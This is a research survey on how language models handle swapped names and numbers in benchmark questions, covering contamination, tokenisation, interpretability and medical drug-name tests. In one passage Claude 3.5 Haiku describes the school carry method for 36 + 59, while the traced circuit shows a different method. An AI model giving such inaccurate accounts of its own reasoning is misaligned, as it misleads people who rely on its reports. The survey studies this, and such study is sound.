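A model that ignored the document and answered from memory would give 14 years as the time between Velanthor's liberation and its new government, which is the figure for France. Tighidet and colleagues measured this with the shortcut rate, the share of a model's wrong answers on invented documents that match the answer for the real document. On reasoning questions, the rate was between 1.0% and 3.2%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, such answers made up about 0.2% of all its answers to reasoning questions. OLMo 3 Instruct wrongly answered 9 to the Velanthor question, which matches the answer for neither country.

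Invented names might not trigger the memory, so the researchers also tried keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. The shortcut rate in the four models tested was still only 2% to 3%, so recall of complete answers is evidently not the main problem. The 2021 results were very different, but those models had no general instruction-following ability and had trained on some of the test questions.

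A low shortcut rate doesn't rule out all use of memory. A model that took 1938 from the document but used a memorized 1958 for the new government would answer 20, which the shortcut rate would not count. Memory could also raise scores on the real documents without causing mistakes on the invented ones. Memorized facts about France could help a model interpret a difficult sentence, but they would not help with Velanthor. This would produce a gap in scores and a low shortcut rate. But it should also produce a gap on questions whose answers stay the same, since a model could have memorized those answers too, and the results on those questions were mixed.

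### Longer names and faulty text

Invented names are probably harder to process for reasons unrelated to what a model knows. "Velanthor" is likely to take several tokens and "France" only one. The new names can also contain more words, as when "Fifth Republic" becomes "Sovereign Pact Stability Council". Tighidet and colleagues did not control for length. A fairer comparison would use real but unrelated names with the same number of tokens.

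Length can't explain all the losses, and different models seem to have different weaknesses. The researchers tested three models on 400 questions whose answers stay the same, changing either only the names or only the numbers and dates in the documents. OLMo 3 Instruct lost 3.8 points with new names and almost nothing with new numbers and dates. Qwen3.5 35B lost 4.5 points with new numbers and dates, even though these are about as long as the originals. Its 1.7-point loss with new names was not significant. OLMo 3 Think had no significant loss from either change.

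Flaws in the documents are harder to rule out as a cause of the lower scores. The Velanthor text describes the Sovereign Pact Stability Council as "a semi-presidential system", which fits a republic but not a council. Errors in recalculating answers would lower scores only on questions whose answers change, and the losses are concentrated in those questions. The losses are also suspiciously similar for models of very different ability. But at least two people reviewed each template, and an audit found problems with only about 1.4% of the questions, which the researchers then corrected. They did not report how people do on the two versions. If people also made more mistakes about Velanthor than about France, the texts would be the likely cause.

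If a model does better because it has often seen the names, it should lose the most on documents with the most common names when those names are changed. The researchers found no clear relationship between the size of the loss and how often the names occur in OLMo 3 Think's training data (a correlation of −0.10, with an interval that includes zero), which is a further reason for caution about the familiarity effect. But all the documents concern well-known subjects, so the test could easily have missed an effect that appears only with obscure ones.

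### Renamed characters in a television drama

Researchers can also use fiction to separate what a model reads from what it remembers. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand insults phrased as compliments, using scenes from the Chinese drama *Empresses in the Palace*. In one scene, a consort congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant within a few days. Everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment implies that the child isn't his.

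The researchers renamed the characters in 508 multiple-choice questions but kept their ranks, relationships and dialogue. They did this twice, with a different set of names each time, and left out questions that depended on a name or that they could not rename cleanly.

| Model | Original names (%) | New names, set A (%) | New names, set B (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.91 | 58.07 | 58.27 | −9.74 |
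| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.81 | 56.69 | 59.84 | −3.54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.50 | 52.36 | 52.95 | −3.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained on the task | 36.22 | 32.09 | 32.87 | −3.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the task | 63.39 | 64.17 | 63.98 | +0.69 |

The loss for Qwen3.8-Max is large and almost identical with both sets of names, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for the smaller losses is weaker. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.1 points with one set and 2.0 with the other, so its result depends on which names replace the originals. All the models ran with thinking switched off. They might have relied less on the names if they had reasoned at length.

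Names probably help because the drama is famous. A model trained on text about the plot may have learned which characters are enemies before it is given the scene. Some use of such knowledge is legitimate, and Jiang and Ferraro argue in *Beyond Math* that understanding a story requires combining background knowledge with the text. But a model that depends on background knowledge will score better on a famous drama than on an unknown one of equal difficulty.

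The trained version of Qwen3-8B is an exception, as it did slightly better with the new names. Kang and colleagues trained it on other questions about the same drama with the original names, which might have made it more dependent on them. But the training used expert explanations of what each speaker meant and how the listeners took it, so it may have taught the model to rely more on the scene itself.

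### Changed numbers in factual claims

A fact-checking model has to compare a claim with evidence and notice when a number is wrong. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) altered the numbers in true claims about quantities to make them false, and left the evidence unchanged. The claims came from published fact-checks, so a model might have seen the originals in training and remembered that they were true.

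The next table shows how some of the models performed without examples in the prompt. The first two columns show accuracy on unaltered claims. The others show how often a model correctly rejected a claim after the change.

| Model | Original true claims (%) | Original false claims (%) | Random number (%) | Number 10% higher, in words (%) | Minus sign added (%) | Number hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
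| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.7 | 93.2 | 96.7 | 83.6 | 54.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.3 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 68.5 | 62.7 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 96.5 | 90.6 | 73.2 | 47.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 76.2 | 95.2 | 89.2 | 86.4 | 33.3 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 86.0 | 95.9 | 87.9 | 78.2 | 34.0 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 93.0 | 78.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 11.3 |

Models usually noticed when a random number of the same length replaced the real one, which suggests they were reading the evidence and not just repeating a remembered verdict. Aarnes and Setty compare each of these scores with the model's accuracy on the original true claims. This misleadingly makes many of the changes look like improvements, because most models were more inclined to answer "false" than "true". GPT-5's score of 89.2%, for example, is 13 points above its score on true claims but 6 points below its score on false ones.

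Smaller changes caused more mistakes. When the researchers raised a number by 10% and wrote it in words, GPT-4o mini rejected only 56.8% of the altered claims. Writing the correct number in words barely affected most models' accuracy, so the size of the change probably mattered more than its form. In some cases a model detected the difference but treated it as too small to matter, as when the claim gave $330,000 and the evidence gave $300,000. Whether that is an error depends on how exact the claim has to be, which matters in uses such as finance.

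Models did worst on claims that would also confuse a person. Changing 4% to −4% makes a claim false, but models often read the minus sign as a stray hyphen. Only 51 claims were of this kind. When hash signs hid the number, models tended to fill it in from the evidence and accept the claim. Aarnes and Setty counted this as wrong, although "can't tell" is arguably a better answer than "true" or "false".

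Adding an example of each kind of change to the prompt helped models reject altered claims, but it also made them more likely to reject true ones. With these examples, the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 88% of the claims with an added minus sign, up from 59%, but its accuracy on unaltered true claims fell from 72% to 63%.

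## What training data and model internals show about names and numbers

A drop in accuracy after a name or number swap is only indirect evidence of what went wrong. Researchers have looked for more direct evidence by counting how often numbers occur in training text, checking whether models remember test questions, and tracing the steps inside a model that lead to an answer. They have found plausible mechanisms for all three explanations of a variant gap. But they mostly used bare calculations or very simple passages and did not test the same models on a set of variants, so it is hard to tell how much each mechanism contributes to the gaps.

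### Numbers that are common in training text

A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well on 23 × 18 as on 24 × 18. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, using GPT-J-6B and two smaller models. All three were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, so the researchers could count how often each number appears in it.

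GPT-J-6B was tested on 5,000 multiplication and 5,000 addition problems, with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. With two solved examples in the prompt, it got 35.9% of the multiplications and 88.2% of the additions right. Its accuracy was higher on the tenth of first numbers that were most common in the training data than on the least common tenth, by 77.6 percentage points for multiplication and 16.8 for addition.

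The researchers say they are not making a causal claim, and differences in difficulty could explain much of this. The most common numbers below 100 probably include many small or round ones, such as 2 and 10, which are easy to multiply by. A comparison of neighbouring numbers is more convincing. GPT-J-6B was over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, although 24 is hardly easier to multiply by. But this is only one pair, and the researchers picked it as an illustration.

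If the effect is real, common numbers may simply be easier for a model to work with, or the model may have memorised the products. When the researchers instead ranked the problems by how often the first number appears within five words of the correct answer, the gap in multiplication rose to 89.9 points, which gives some support to memorisation.

Later evidence for frequency effects is weaker. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found no strong effect on addition in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they had to estimate frequency from the order in which tokens entered the models' vocabulary because OpenAI has not published its training data. Tighidet and colleagues, who had real frequency counts for OLMo 3 Think, found no clear effect for names either.

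### Completing truncated test questions

A model trained on a test question may be able to finish it after seeing only the beginning. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut off questions from mathematics tests and had models continue them. One problem is to count the integers n greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given the first 40% of the text, which ends before 2²⁴ appears, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word and correctly answered 7, while Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

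The table shows how often models completed a question exactly when they saw the first 60% of it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen2.5 models had clearly memorised many questions from the first three tests. They could not complete questions from AIME 2025 or this version of LiveMathBench, both of which came out after the models did. Minerva Math is an older public test, so its low rates show that publication does not always lead to memorisation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. Wu and colleagues report similar signs of memorisation in the later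 Qwen3 models.

This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show that the models would fail if the numbers changed, because a model that has memorised a question may also be able to solve it with different values. Wu and colleagues did not test number swaps. If memorisation causes a variant gap, models should lose the most accuracy on the questions they can complete from memory.

Wu and colleagues also used contamination to explain a puzzling result in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but they did little for Llama 3.1 8B or made it worse. The researchers argue that random rewards strengthen outputs that were already very likely, including memorised answers. On newly generated calculations, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

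The comparison fits their explanation, but the two sets of problems differ in more than contamination. MATH-500 consists mostly of worded problems, while the new ones are long calculations whose answers often have many decimal places. The researchers also had to give partial credit for near misses on the new problems. MATH-500 questions with new numbers would have been a closer comparison.

### Increasing memorisation on purpose

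Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of memorisation. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, trained sets of models that differ only in how strongly the training pushes them to memorise. Ordinary training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the correct next token. Zhang and Emami mixed this penalty with a sharper one that is especially severe when the model prefers a wrong token:

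penalty = (1 − α) × ordinary penalty + α × sharper penalty

Training is ordinary at α = 0, and the pressure to memorise grows as α approaches 1. For each of five question-answering tests, the researchers added 50 questions and their answers to the training text and held back 950 others. They did this with six models.

Raising α from 0 to 1 increased accuracy on the 50 seen questions by roughly 3 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model and test. Accuracy on the unseen questions changed by less than one point. Memorisation alone can therefore create a gap between old and new questions without making a model worse at the new ones. If memorisation caused a variant gap, the original score would be too high, and the score on the variants would be the better measure of the model's ability.

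Zhang and Emami also checked whether models trained to memorise more are less robust when the text of a question changes. They used SWAG, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations. At α = 0, GPT-2 Small scored 29.5% on the original questions and 29.2% on altered ones. At α = 1, it scored 30.9% and 29.5%. They call this inconclusive. Guessing would score 25%, so the test was unlikely to show a clear difference.

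The results on seen and unseen questions need some caution too. The paper reports two different accuracies for GPT-2 Small on unseen questions from the same science test, 45.8% in one table and 63.2% in another, both with ordinary training. The researchers conclude that common sequences of words are easier to memorise than rare ones, but common words are easier to predict in any text, and the predictions for rare sequences improved more as α increased.

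### How long numbers split into tokens

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, while commas group digits starting from the right. Singh and Strouse tested whether the direction of grouping affects addition by writing the same problems with and without commas, since a comma forces the model to split the number there. The table shows the tokens for one problem, leaving out the commas.

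| | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 / 208 / 0 | 8 / 302 / 080 |
| Second number | 352 / 945 / 6 | 3 / 529 / 456 |
| Sum | 118 / 315 / 36 | 11 / 831 / 536 |

When digits are grouped into tokens from the right, each group in a sum comes from adding the matching groups of the two numbers, plus any carry. In 8,302,080 + 3,529,456, the last tokens give 080 + 456 = 536, the middle ones give 302 + 529 = 831, and the first ones give 8 + 3 = 11.

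When digits are grouped from the left, the tokens of the sum don't line up with those of the numbers added, because the sum is one digit longer. The first tokens give 830 + 352 = 1182, and a carry makes it 1183. Only 118 fits into the first token of the sum, so the 3 goes at the start of the second token. The model must therefore combine digits from different places in the original numbers to produce one token of the answer.

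On 90 problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, GPT-3.5 got 75.6% right without commas and 97.8% with them. GPT-4 got 84.4% and 98.9%. Other separators worked about as well as commas when they produced the same grouping. Extra spaces or separators that still grouped the digits from the left did not help. The grouping is therefore a more likely cause of the improvement than familiarity with commas.

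In a larger test without commas, GPT-3.5 solved 8.25% of the problems whose sum was longer than both numbers. When it gave a wrong answer of the right length, the first three digits were always correct and the fourth was always wrong. In the example, the fourth digit is the 3 that moves into the next token. More carries make addition harder for people, but they had no clear effect on the model.

The main difficulty, though, seems to be producing an answer with an extra digit. GPT-3.5 solved about 94% of the problems in which the sum was as long as the longer number. In most of these, the two numbers had different lengths, so their tokens were also misaligned, which means that misalignment alone doesn't explain the errors.

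These results support the explanation that swapping numbers can make a question harder, here for a reason a human tester could easily overlook. Their relevance to school arithmetic is less certain, because most values in GSM-Symbolic are too short for these models to split. A sum such as 950 + 125 = 1075 does produce a split answer, but Singh and Strouse did not test numbers that short.

The effect was much weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, but it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. When the researchers' examples led GPT-3.5 to repeat each problem with commas before solving it, the model did almost as well as when the problem already had commas. Models that write out their working may therefore be able to avoid much of the difficulty.

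Another solution is to give every number a single token, whatever its length. Kreitner and colleagues propose doing this with a method called BitTokens. They hope it will shorten the working that models write out for simple calculations, leaving more room for logical steps. So far they have tested it only on small models. A full-size system would also have to recognise numbers in different notations and give answers to a suitable precision.

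### How a model adds 36 and 59

Tokenisation determines a model's input, but not how the model calculates with it. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method for following the calculation. Researchers replace parts of the model with a substitute that is easier to interpret, then draw a graph of which internal features affect which others as it produces an answer. A feature is a pattern of activity that occurs in recognisable situations, such as when a number ends in 9.

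The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, has two main paths:

1. Some features respond to the approximate size of the numbers. One responds to adding something near 36 to something near 60, and it activates another feature for a sum near 92.
2. Other features respond to the last digits. One responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.
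3. The two results together determine the answer. The nearest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest.

The estimate only has to be within five of the correct sum. If it were further off, this procedure would give 85 or 105, an error of exactly ten. When asked how it got 95, the model described the usual school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the graph shows a different method.

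The model uses the same last-digit feature in other settings, such as when it predicts the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. The answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, which again requires adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. When researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

This is good evidence that the model can reuse a calculation with new numbers and in a new context. Memorised test answers are therefore unlikely to explain its success on simple sums. But the evidence comes from a few examples in one model, and the graphs show only part of what happens inside it.

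### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar combination of rules in four open models, including Llama 3 8B. Their main example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron, a single unit in the model, activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range slightly more likely. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Together, these small contributions give 158 the highest score.

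Researchers found that about 200 neurons in each of Llama 3 8B's later layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorising answers and following a general method. To test it, they switched off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fit the rule, and by less on other problems.

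Nikankin and colleagues also looked at why the model sometimes fails. Problems it got wrong matched at least as many neurons as those it got right, but the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. Because a new pair of numbers matches a different set of neurons, a model could solve one variant of a problem and fail another with equally large numbers, even if a person would find both equally hard.

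It is unclear how often this happens in word problems. Nikankin and colleagues studied bare calculations with numbers that the models read as single tokens, and they note that models that read each digit as a separate token might work differently. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' check, Gemma2-9b-it rarely got additions of this size wrong. For a model that reliable, weak support for particular sums can explain only a small part of a variant gap.

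Kantamneni and Tegmark give a competing account, in which models use a more general method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add by rotation, much as a clock hand moves forward. On a dial marked 0 to 9, moving nine places forward from 6 lands on 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. This method should work for all numbers the model represents accurately, whereas a collection of separate rules could fail on almost any addition problem.

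But models may represent some numbers less accurately than others. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) examined embeddings, the lists of values a model uses to represent each token when it starts processing a text. In most of the models tested, the embeddings of numbers closely followed a wave-like pattern. Deviations from the pattern explained some arithmetic errors, and correcting the deviations improved accuracy.

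Of the work on model internals, this study comes closest to showing that particular values can disrupt an otherwise sound method. It would support the familiarity explanation more directly if the poorly represented numbers were also rare in training text. OLMo 2 32B did not follow the pattern. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe the representations differently, with a separate code for each digit. Researchers still disagree about exactly how models represent numbers.

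### Matching names with facts

Solving a word problem also requires tracking which facts belong to which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this with short passages in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* In one passage, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, a model has to connect him with Thailand rather than France.

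The researchers propose that the model gives Alice and France one internal tag, and Bob and Thailand another. To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the country with the same tag as his. Each tag is a vector, or list of values, that the model adds to its representation of a word:

representation of Bob = vector for the name "Bob" + tag for the second person

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags while leaving the names and countries unchanged. They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, which largely cancels out the effects of particular words. They then added this difference to the representation of one country and subtracted it from that of the other. If the tags work as proposed, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still gave the answer that matched the text.

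| Change inside the model | Correct for the first person (%) | Correct for the second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries' tags swapped | 0 | 3 |
| People's tags swapped | 0 | 1 |
| Both swapped | 97 | 99 |

Swapping either pair of tags almost completely reversed the answers, and swapping both restored them. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size. The intervention worked better in larger models, and tags taken from one kind of passage often worked in another.

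These results help explain why swapping one common name for another barely affects how models do on school arithmetic. If the tag is separate from the name, replacing Sophie with Grace should not change which toys the model associates with her. The names in the main experiments were all single tokens, so the results might differ for rare or invented names.

Binding failures could also explain some set-up errors, such as assigning one person's quantity to another, and perhaps some of Gemma-2b's difficulties in Długosz and colleagues' rerun. Feng and Steinhardt did not study arithmetic problems, but researchers could test whether binding failures contribute to a variant gap by correcting the tags in variants that a model gets wrong and seeing whether its answers improve.

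Later work suggests that the name itself can matter more in longer texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten tasks. The models could use position to find a matching item near the beginning or end of a passage, but position became unreliable in the middle. There they relied more on two other mechanisms, one that uses the name to find the item paired with it and one that points directly to the item that answers the question.

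Models might be worse at finding the information paired with a name when the name is rare, especially in a passage with many people or places. If so, name swaps should hurt performance more in long documents than in short word problems, which usually mention only a few people. The losses on documents about invented countries fit this idea, but those documents also changed in other ways, and the study of binding mechanisms did not compare familiar names with unfamiliar ones.

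### Recognising familiar names

Models can also have an internal signal for whether they recognise a name. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers that it has no record of him. Features that lead it to decline are active by default when someone asks it a question. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress the default ones, so the model answers "basketball".

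Researchers tested this by activating the features for known people and answers while asking the model about Batkin, and it named a sport. But activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so these features are only part of the mechanism.

This is direct evidence that the familiarity of a name can change a model's behaviour. But the question about Batkin requires knowledge from outside the prompt, so the model can reasonably treat an unfamiliar name differently. In a word problem or a document about Velanthor, the text supplies the facts, but the same signal might still make a model too ready to say that an answer is missing. Researchers could check by counting how often the model declines to answer before and after the names change.

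## Drug names and clinical quantities in medical tests

Swapping one drug name for another can change the correct answer to a medical question, so testers have to know whether a given swap does. The same is true of changes to the numbers in a patient's record. A reliable model should give the same diagnosis when a temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but its answer should change if a worse kidney reading makes a drug unsafe.

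### Brand names in place of generic names

Ibuprofen is a generic name, and Advil is a brand name for the same drug. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, tested whether models answer equally well with either kind of name. They took multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams, and MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical exams, and used a program to replace the generic names with brand names. Two physicians reviewed the results and removed questions that no longer made sense. In some, for instance, the program had replaced a drug given intravenously with the brand name of a skin treatment. This left 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. The researchers tested 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

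| Model | Generic names (%) | Brand names (%) | Change on MedQA (points) | Change on MedMCQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97.3 | 96.9 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 87.4 | −1.9 | −4.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.6 | 84.9 | −1.3 | −4.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1 | 81.6 | −2.4 | −6.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.6 | 69.7 | −2.4 | −11.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 76.6 | 72.8 | −1.3 | −6.3 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4 | 73.4 | +2.4 | +5.8 |
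| Phi-3-medium | 65.4 | 56.9 | −5.0 | −12.1 |

Accuracy fell by about 4 points on average. The seven commercial models lost 1.6 points and the 16 open ones lost 4.9, but some of the commercial scores look wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo reportedly scored 7 points higher than GPT-4o on the original questions, although it was a much weaker model, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored almost 10 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Without those two and Gemini 1 Pro, which improved, the commercial models lost between 2.6 and 4.5 points.

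When Gallifant and colleagues tested models on matching brand and generic drug names in multiple-choice questions, the larger open models and the commercial ones were right more than 97% of the time. Missing knowledge of the pairs therefore can't explain most of the drop, although picking a match from a short list is easier than recalling it unprompted in the middle of a clinical question.

### Contamination or unfamiliar names

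The researchers suspected that models had memorised the questions. They searched Dolma, an open training collection of about three trillion tokens, for short sequences from each test. By their measure, 99.21% of the MedQA test set overlapped with Dolma, compared with 34.13% for MedMCQA. Yet the average drop was smaller on MedQA (2.4 points) than on MedMCQA (5.4 points), the opposite of what would be expected if memorised wording had caused it.

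Gallifant and colleagues nevertheless think contamination explains this difference. As evidence, they cite an OLMo model trained only on Dolma, which lost nothing on MedQA and 3 points on MedMCQA. But it scored only 31% on MedQA, where guessing would give 25%, so its score had little room to fall. Contamination could also keep scores up, because a model that knows a question very well may still recognise it after one name changes, and the remembered answer is still right. Something else would then have to explain why scores fell.

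The overlap figures are also hard to interpret because the search was for sequences of eight units. A stock exam phrase such as "which of the following is the most likely" could produce a match even if the rest of the question was absent.

Unfamiliar names are a better explanation. The median generic name appears 136,682 times in Dolma, and the median brand name only 698 times. MedMCQA's questions are also shorter, so the drug's name probably supplies more of the information needed to answer.

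The best evidence of overfitting comes from models with extra medical training. One such version of Llama-3-8B scored 85% on the original questions and 70% with brand names, while the standard model scored 60% and 53%. The medically trained version's lead fell from 25 points to 17, so some, but not all, of its improvement evidently depended on the familiar wording.

*When helpfulness backfires*, a later study that reused the list of name pairs, found that models don't reliably refuse illogical medical requests even when they know enough to spot the flaw. Similarly, a model may know that two names refer to the same drug but fail to use this fact.

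### Guessing a drug's class from its ending

Many generic names also have a standard ending that indicates the type of drug, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. Brand names usually lack this clue, so replacing a generic name with a brand name could make a question harder for students as well as models. Gallifant and colleagues did not separate this effect from the effect of brand names being rarer.

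In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at how much models rely on such clues. They took 653 drugs from an American Medical Association list of affixes, the standard parts of drug names, usually endings. They replaced the affix, the rest of the name (the stem), or both with invented strings.

| Name | Stem | Affix |
|---|---|---|
| ampicillin | real | real |
| dimicillin | invented | real |
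| ampiglimto | real | invented |
| dimiglimto | invented | invented |

For each name, they measured the probability p that the model gave to the right answer. In one format it had to choose the drug's definition from four options, one of which was that the drug does not exist. In the other, it had to say whether the drug worked for a particular condition, and p was the probability of "yes". The scores for ampicillin would be:

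total signal = p(ampicillin) − p(dimiglimto)

affix score = [p(dimicillin) − p(dimiglimto)] / total signal

stem score = [p(ampiglimto) − p(dimiglimto)] / total signal

whole-name score = 1 − affix score − stem score

Suppose the four probabilities, in table order, are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The total signal is 0.8 and the affix score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the ending alone accounts for three quarters of the model's apparent knowledge. The stem score and the whole-name score are 0.125 each. A high whole-name score would mean that the model's answer depended on the complete name, which is the best sign that it has learned about the particular drug.

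The researchers repeated this with ten sets of invented strings per drug. If the total signal was not reliably above 0.1, they classed the drug as having no signal. Otherwise they classed it by its highest score, or as mixed if the top two scores were close. The table gives the share of drugs in each class for two open models with 7 billion parameters.

| Main source of the signal | OLMo 3, definitions (%) | OLMo 3, yes or no (%) | Qwen2.5, definitions (%) | Qwen2.5, yes or no (%) |
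|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole name | 18 | 26 | 24 | 29 |
| Affix | 18 | 12 | 32 | 17 |
| Stem | 2 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Mixed | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| No reliable signal | 59 | 51 | 38 | 40 |

OLMo 3 thus relied mainly on the affix for 12% to 18% of the drugs and showed little sign of specific knowledge for 51% to 59%. The result is most convincing for definitions, where OLMo 3 answered correctly for only 21% of the drugs with no signal, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The yes-or-no results are less clear, because a model that answers yes to every name will show no signal even for drugs it has learned about. For example, Meditron, a medical version of Qwen2.5, answered yes to almost any name and had no signal for 73% of the drugs.

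These percentages don't describe the drugs that patients usually ask about. The list has one example for each affix, so an obscure class counts as much as a common one.

According to *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), an article by Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, the model depended more on the affix when a drug was rarer in its training data. The correlation between affix score and frequency was weak, at −0.21 for definitions and −0.06, which is not significant, in the yes-or-no format. Whole-name scores rose with frequency in both formats, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.19. These figures exclude the drugs with no signal.

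Mo and colleagues also ran the model on a fully invented drug name and inserted the internal activity produced by a name with a real affix. For drugs in the affix class, this had most of the effect of inserting the activity produced by the complete real name.

The models seldom mentioned this shortcut. For 70 real drugs in the affix class, OLMo 3 chose the right definition 56 times but mentioned the affix in only three of its explanations. It mentioned the affix more often for invented names with real affixes, in 12 of 26 such answers. The shortcut can also cause factual errors. When asked about seliciclib, a real drug, OLMo 3 attributed the trial results of other cancer drugs ending in "-ciclib" to it.

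### Drugs that do not exist

In a test of ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, the models were more likely to treat an invented drug name as real if it contained a real affix than if it was wholly invented. For example, "tablecillin" could pass as a medicine. Two medical models were the most likely to accept invented drugs in open-ended answers. Step-by-step reasoning made models less likely to accept invented drugs, but also slightly less likely to recognise real ones.

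It is reasonable to guess that dimicillin is an antibiotic, because the ending "-cillin" is meant to show a drug's class. The same guess would be useful for a real drug approved after the model's training. Presenting the guess as fact is dangerous, though, and most of the answers that accepted a made-up name expressed no uncertainty.

A name does not always need a familiar ending for models to mistake it for a drug. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise fabricated medications. Mo and colleagues cite it as showing that models mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs. Few Pokémon names sound like medicines, so their place in the list may have been enough to mislead the models.

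Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a test of chatbots on fictional patients, each with one made-up disease, symptom or test result. The chatbots often repeated the made-up term and explained it confidently, but a one-line warning in the prompt greatly reduced these errors.

Models differ widely in how well they handle invented names. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up species of microbe and explicitly allowed them to answer that a species was unknown. About a third of all answers treated the species as real. GPT-5 rejected 97.5% of the made-up species, and Llama 3.2 3B only 8%. The test used microbes rather than drugs, but the result suggests that models can learn to reject plausible names, at least when the prompt makes it easy.

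### Replacing the wrong answers

In *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) replaced a drug or disease name in one of the wrong options with another from lists of about 2,300 drugs and 9,800 diseases. They left the question and the right answer unchanged. If the model still answered correctly, they tried another replacement, up to a fixed number of attempts.

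They chose each replacement name with probability proportional to hⁿ, where h measures how much the name differs in meaning from the right answer. A positive n favours names unlike the right answer, a negative n favours similar ones, and n = 0 makes every name equally likely.

Xian and colleagues conclude that models' medical knowledge is brittle, but their main example shows a weakness in their method, which replaces wrong answer options with others of the same type. A woman taking the antidepressant phenelzine develops a severe headache after a wine tasting, and the question asks what is most likely to be elevated. The answer is blood pressure, because phenelzine can interact dangerously with some wines and foods. When "parathyroid hormone" replaced "creatine phosphokinase" among the wrong options, the model no longer answered correctly. However, the woman also has a significant vitamin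 D deficiency, which often raises parathyroid hormone, so the new option was partly right. A replacement of the same type is not guaranteed to be wrong, and a search for options that mislead the model will tend to find the defensible ones.

Unlike the test with brand names, the method counts a failure if any of several replacements misleads the model, so it measures performance in bad cases rather than on average.

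### The same measurements in different notes

With clinical numbers, testers first have to decide what effect a change should have.

| Change | Effect on the right answer |
|---|---|
| "Blood pressure of 120 over 80" becomes "BP 120/80" | None |
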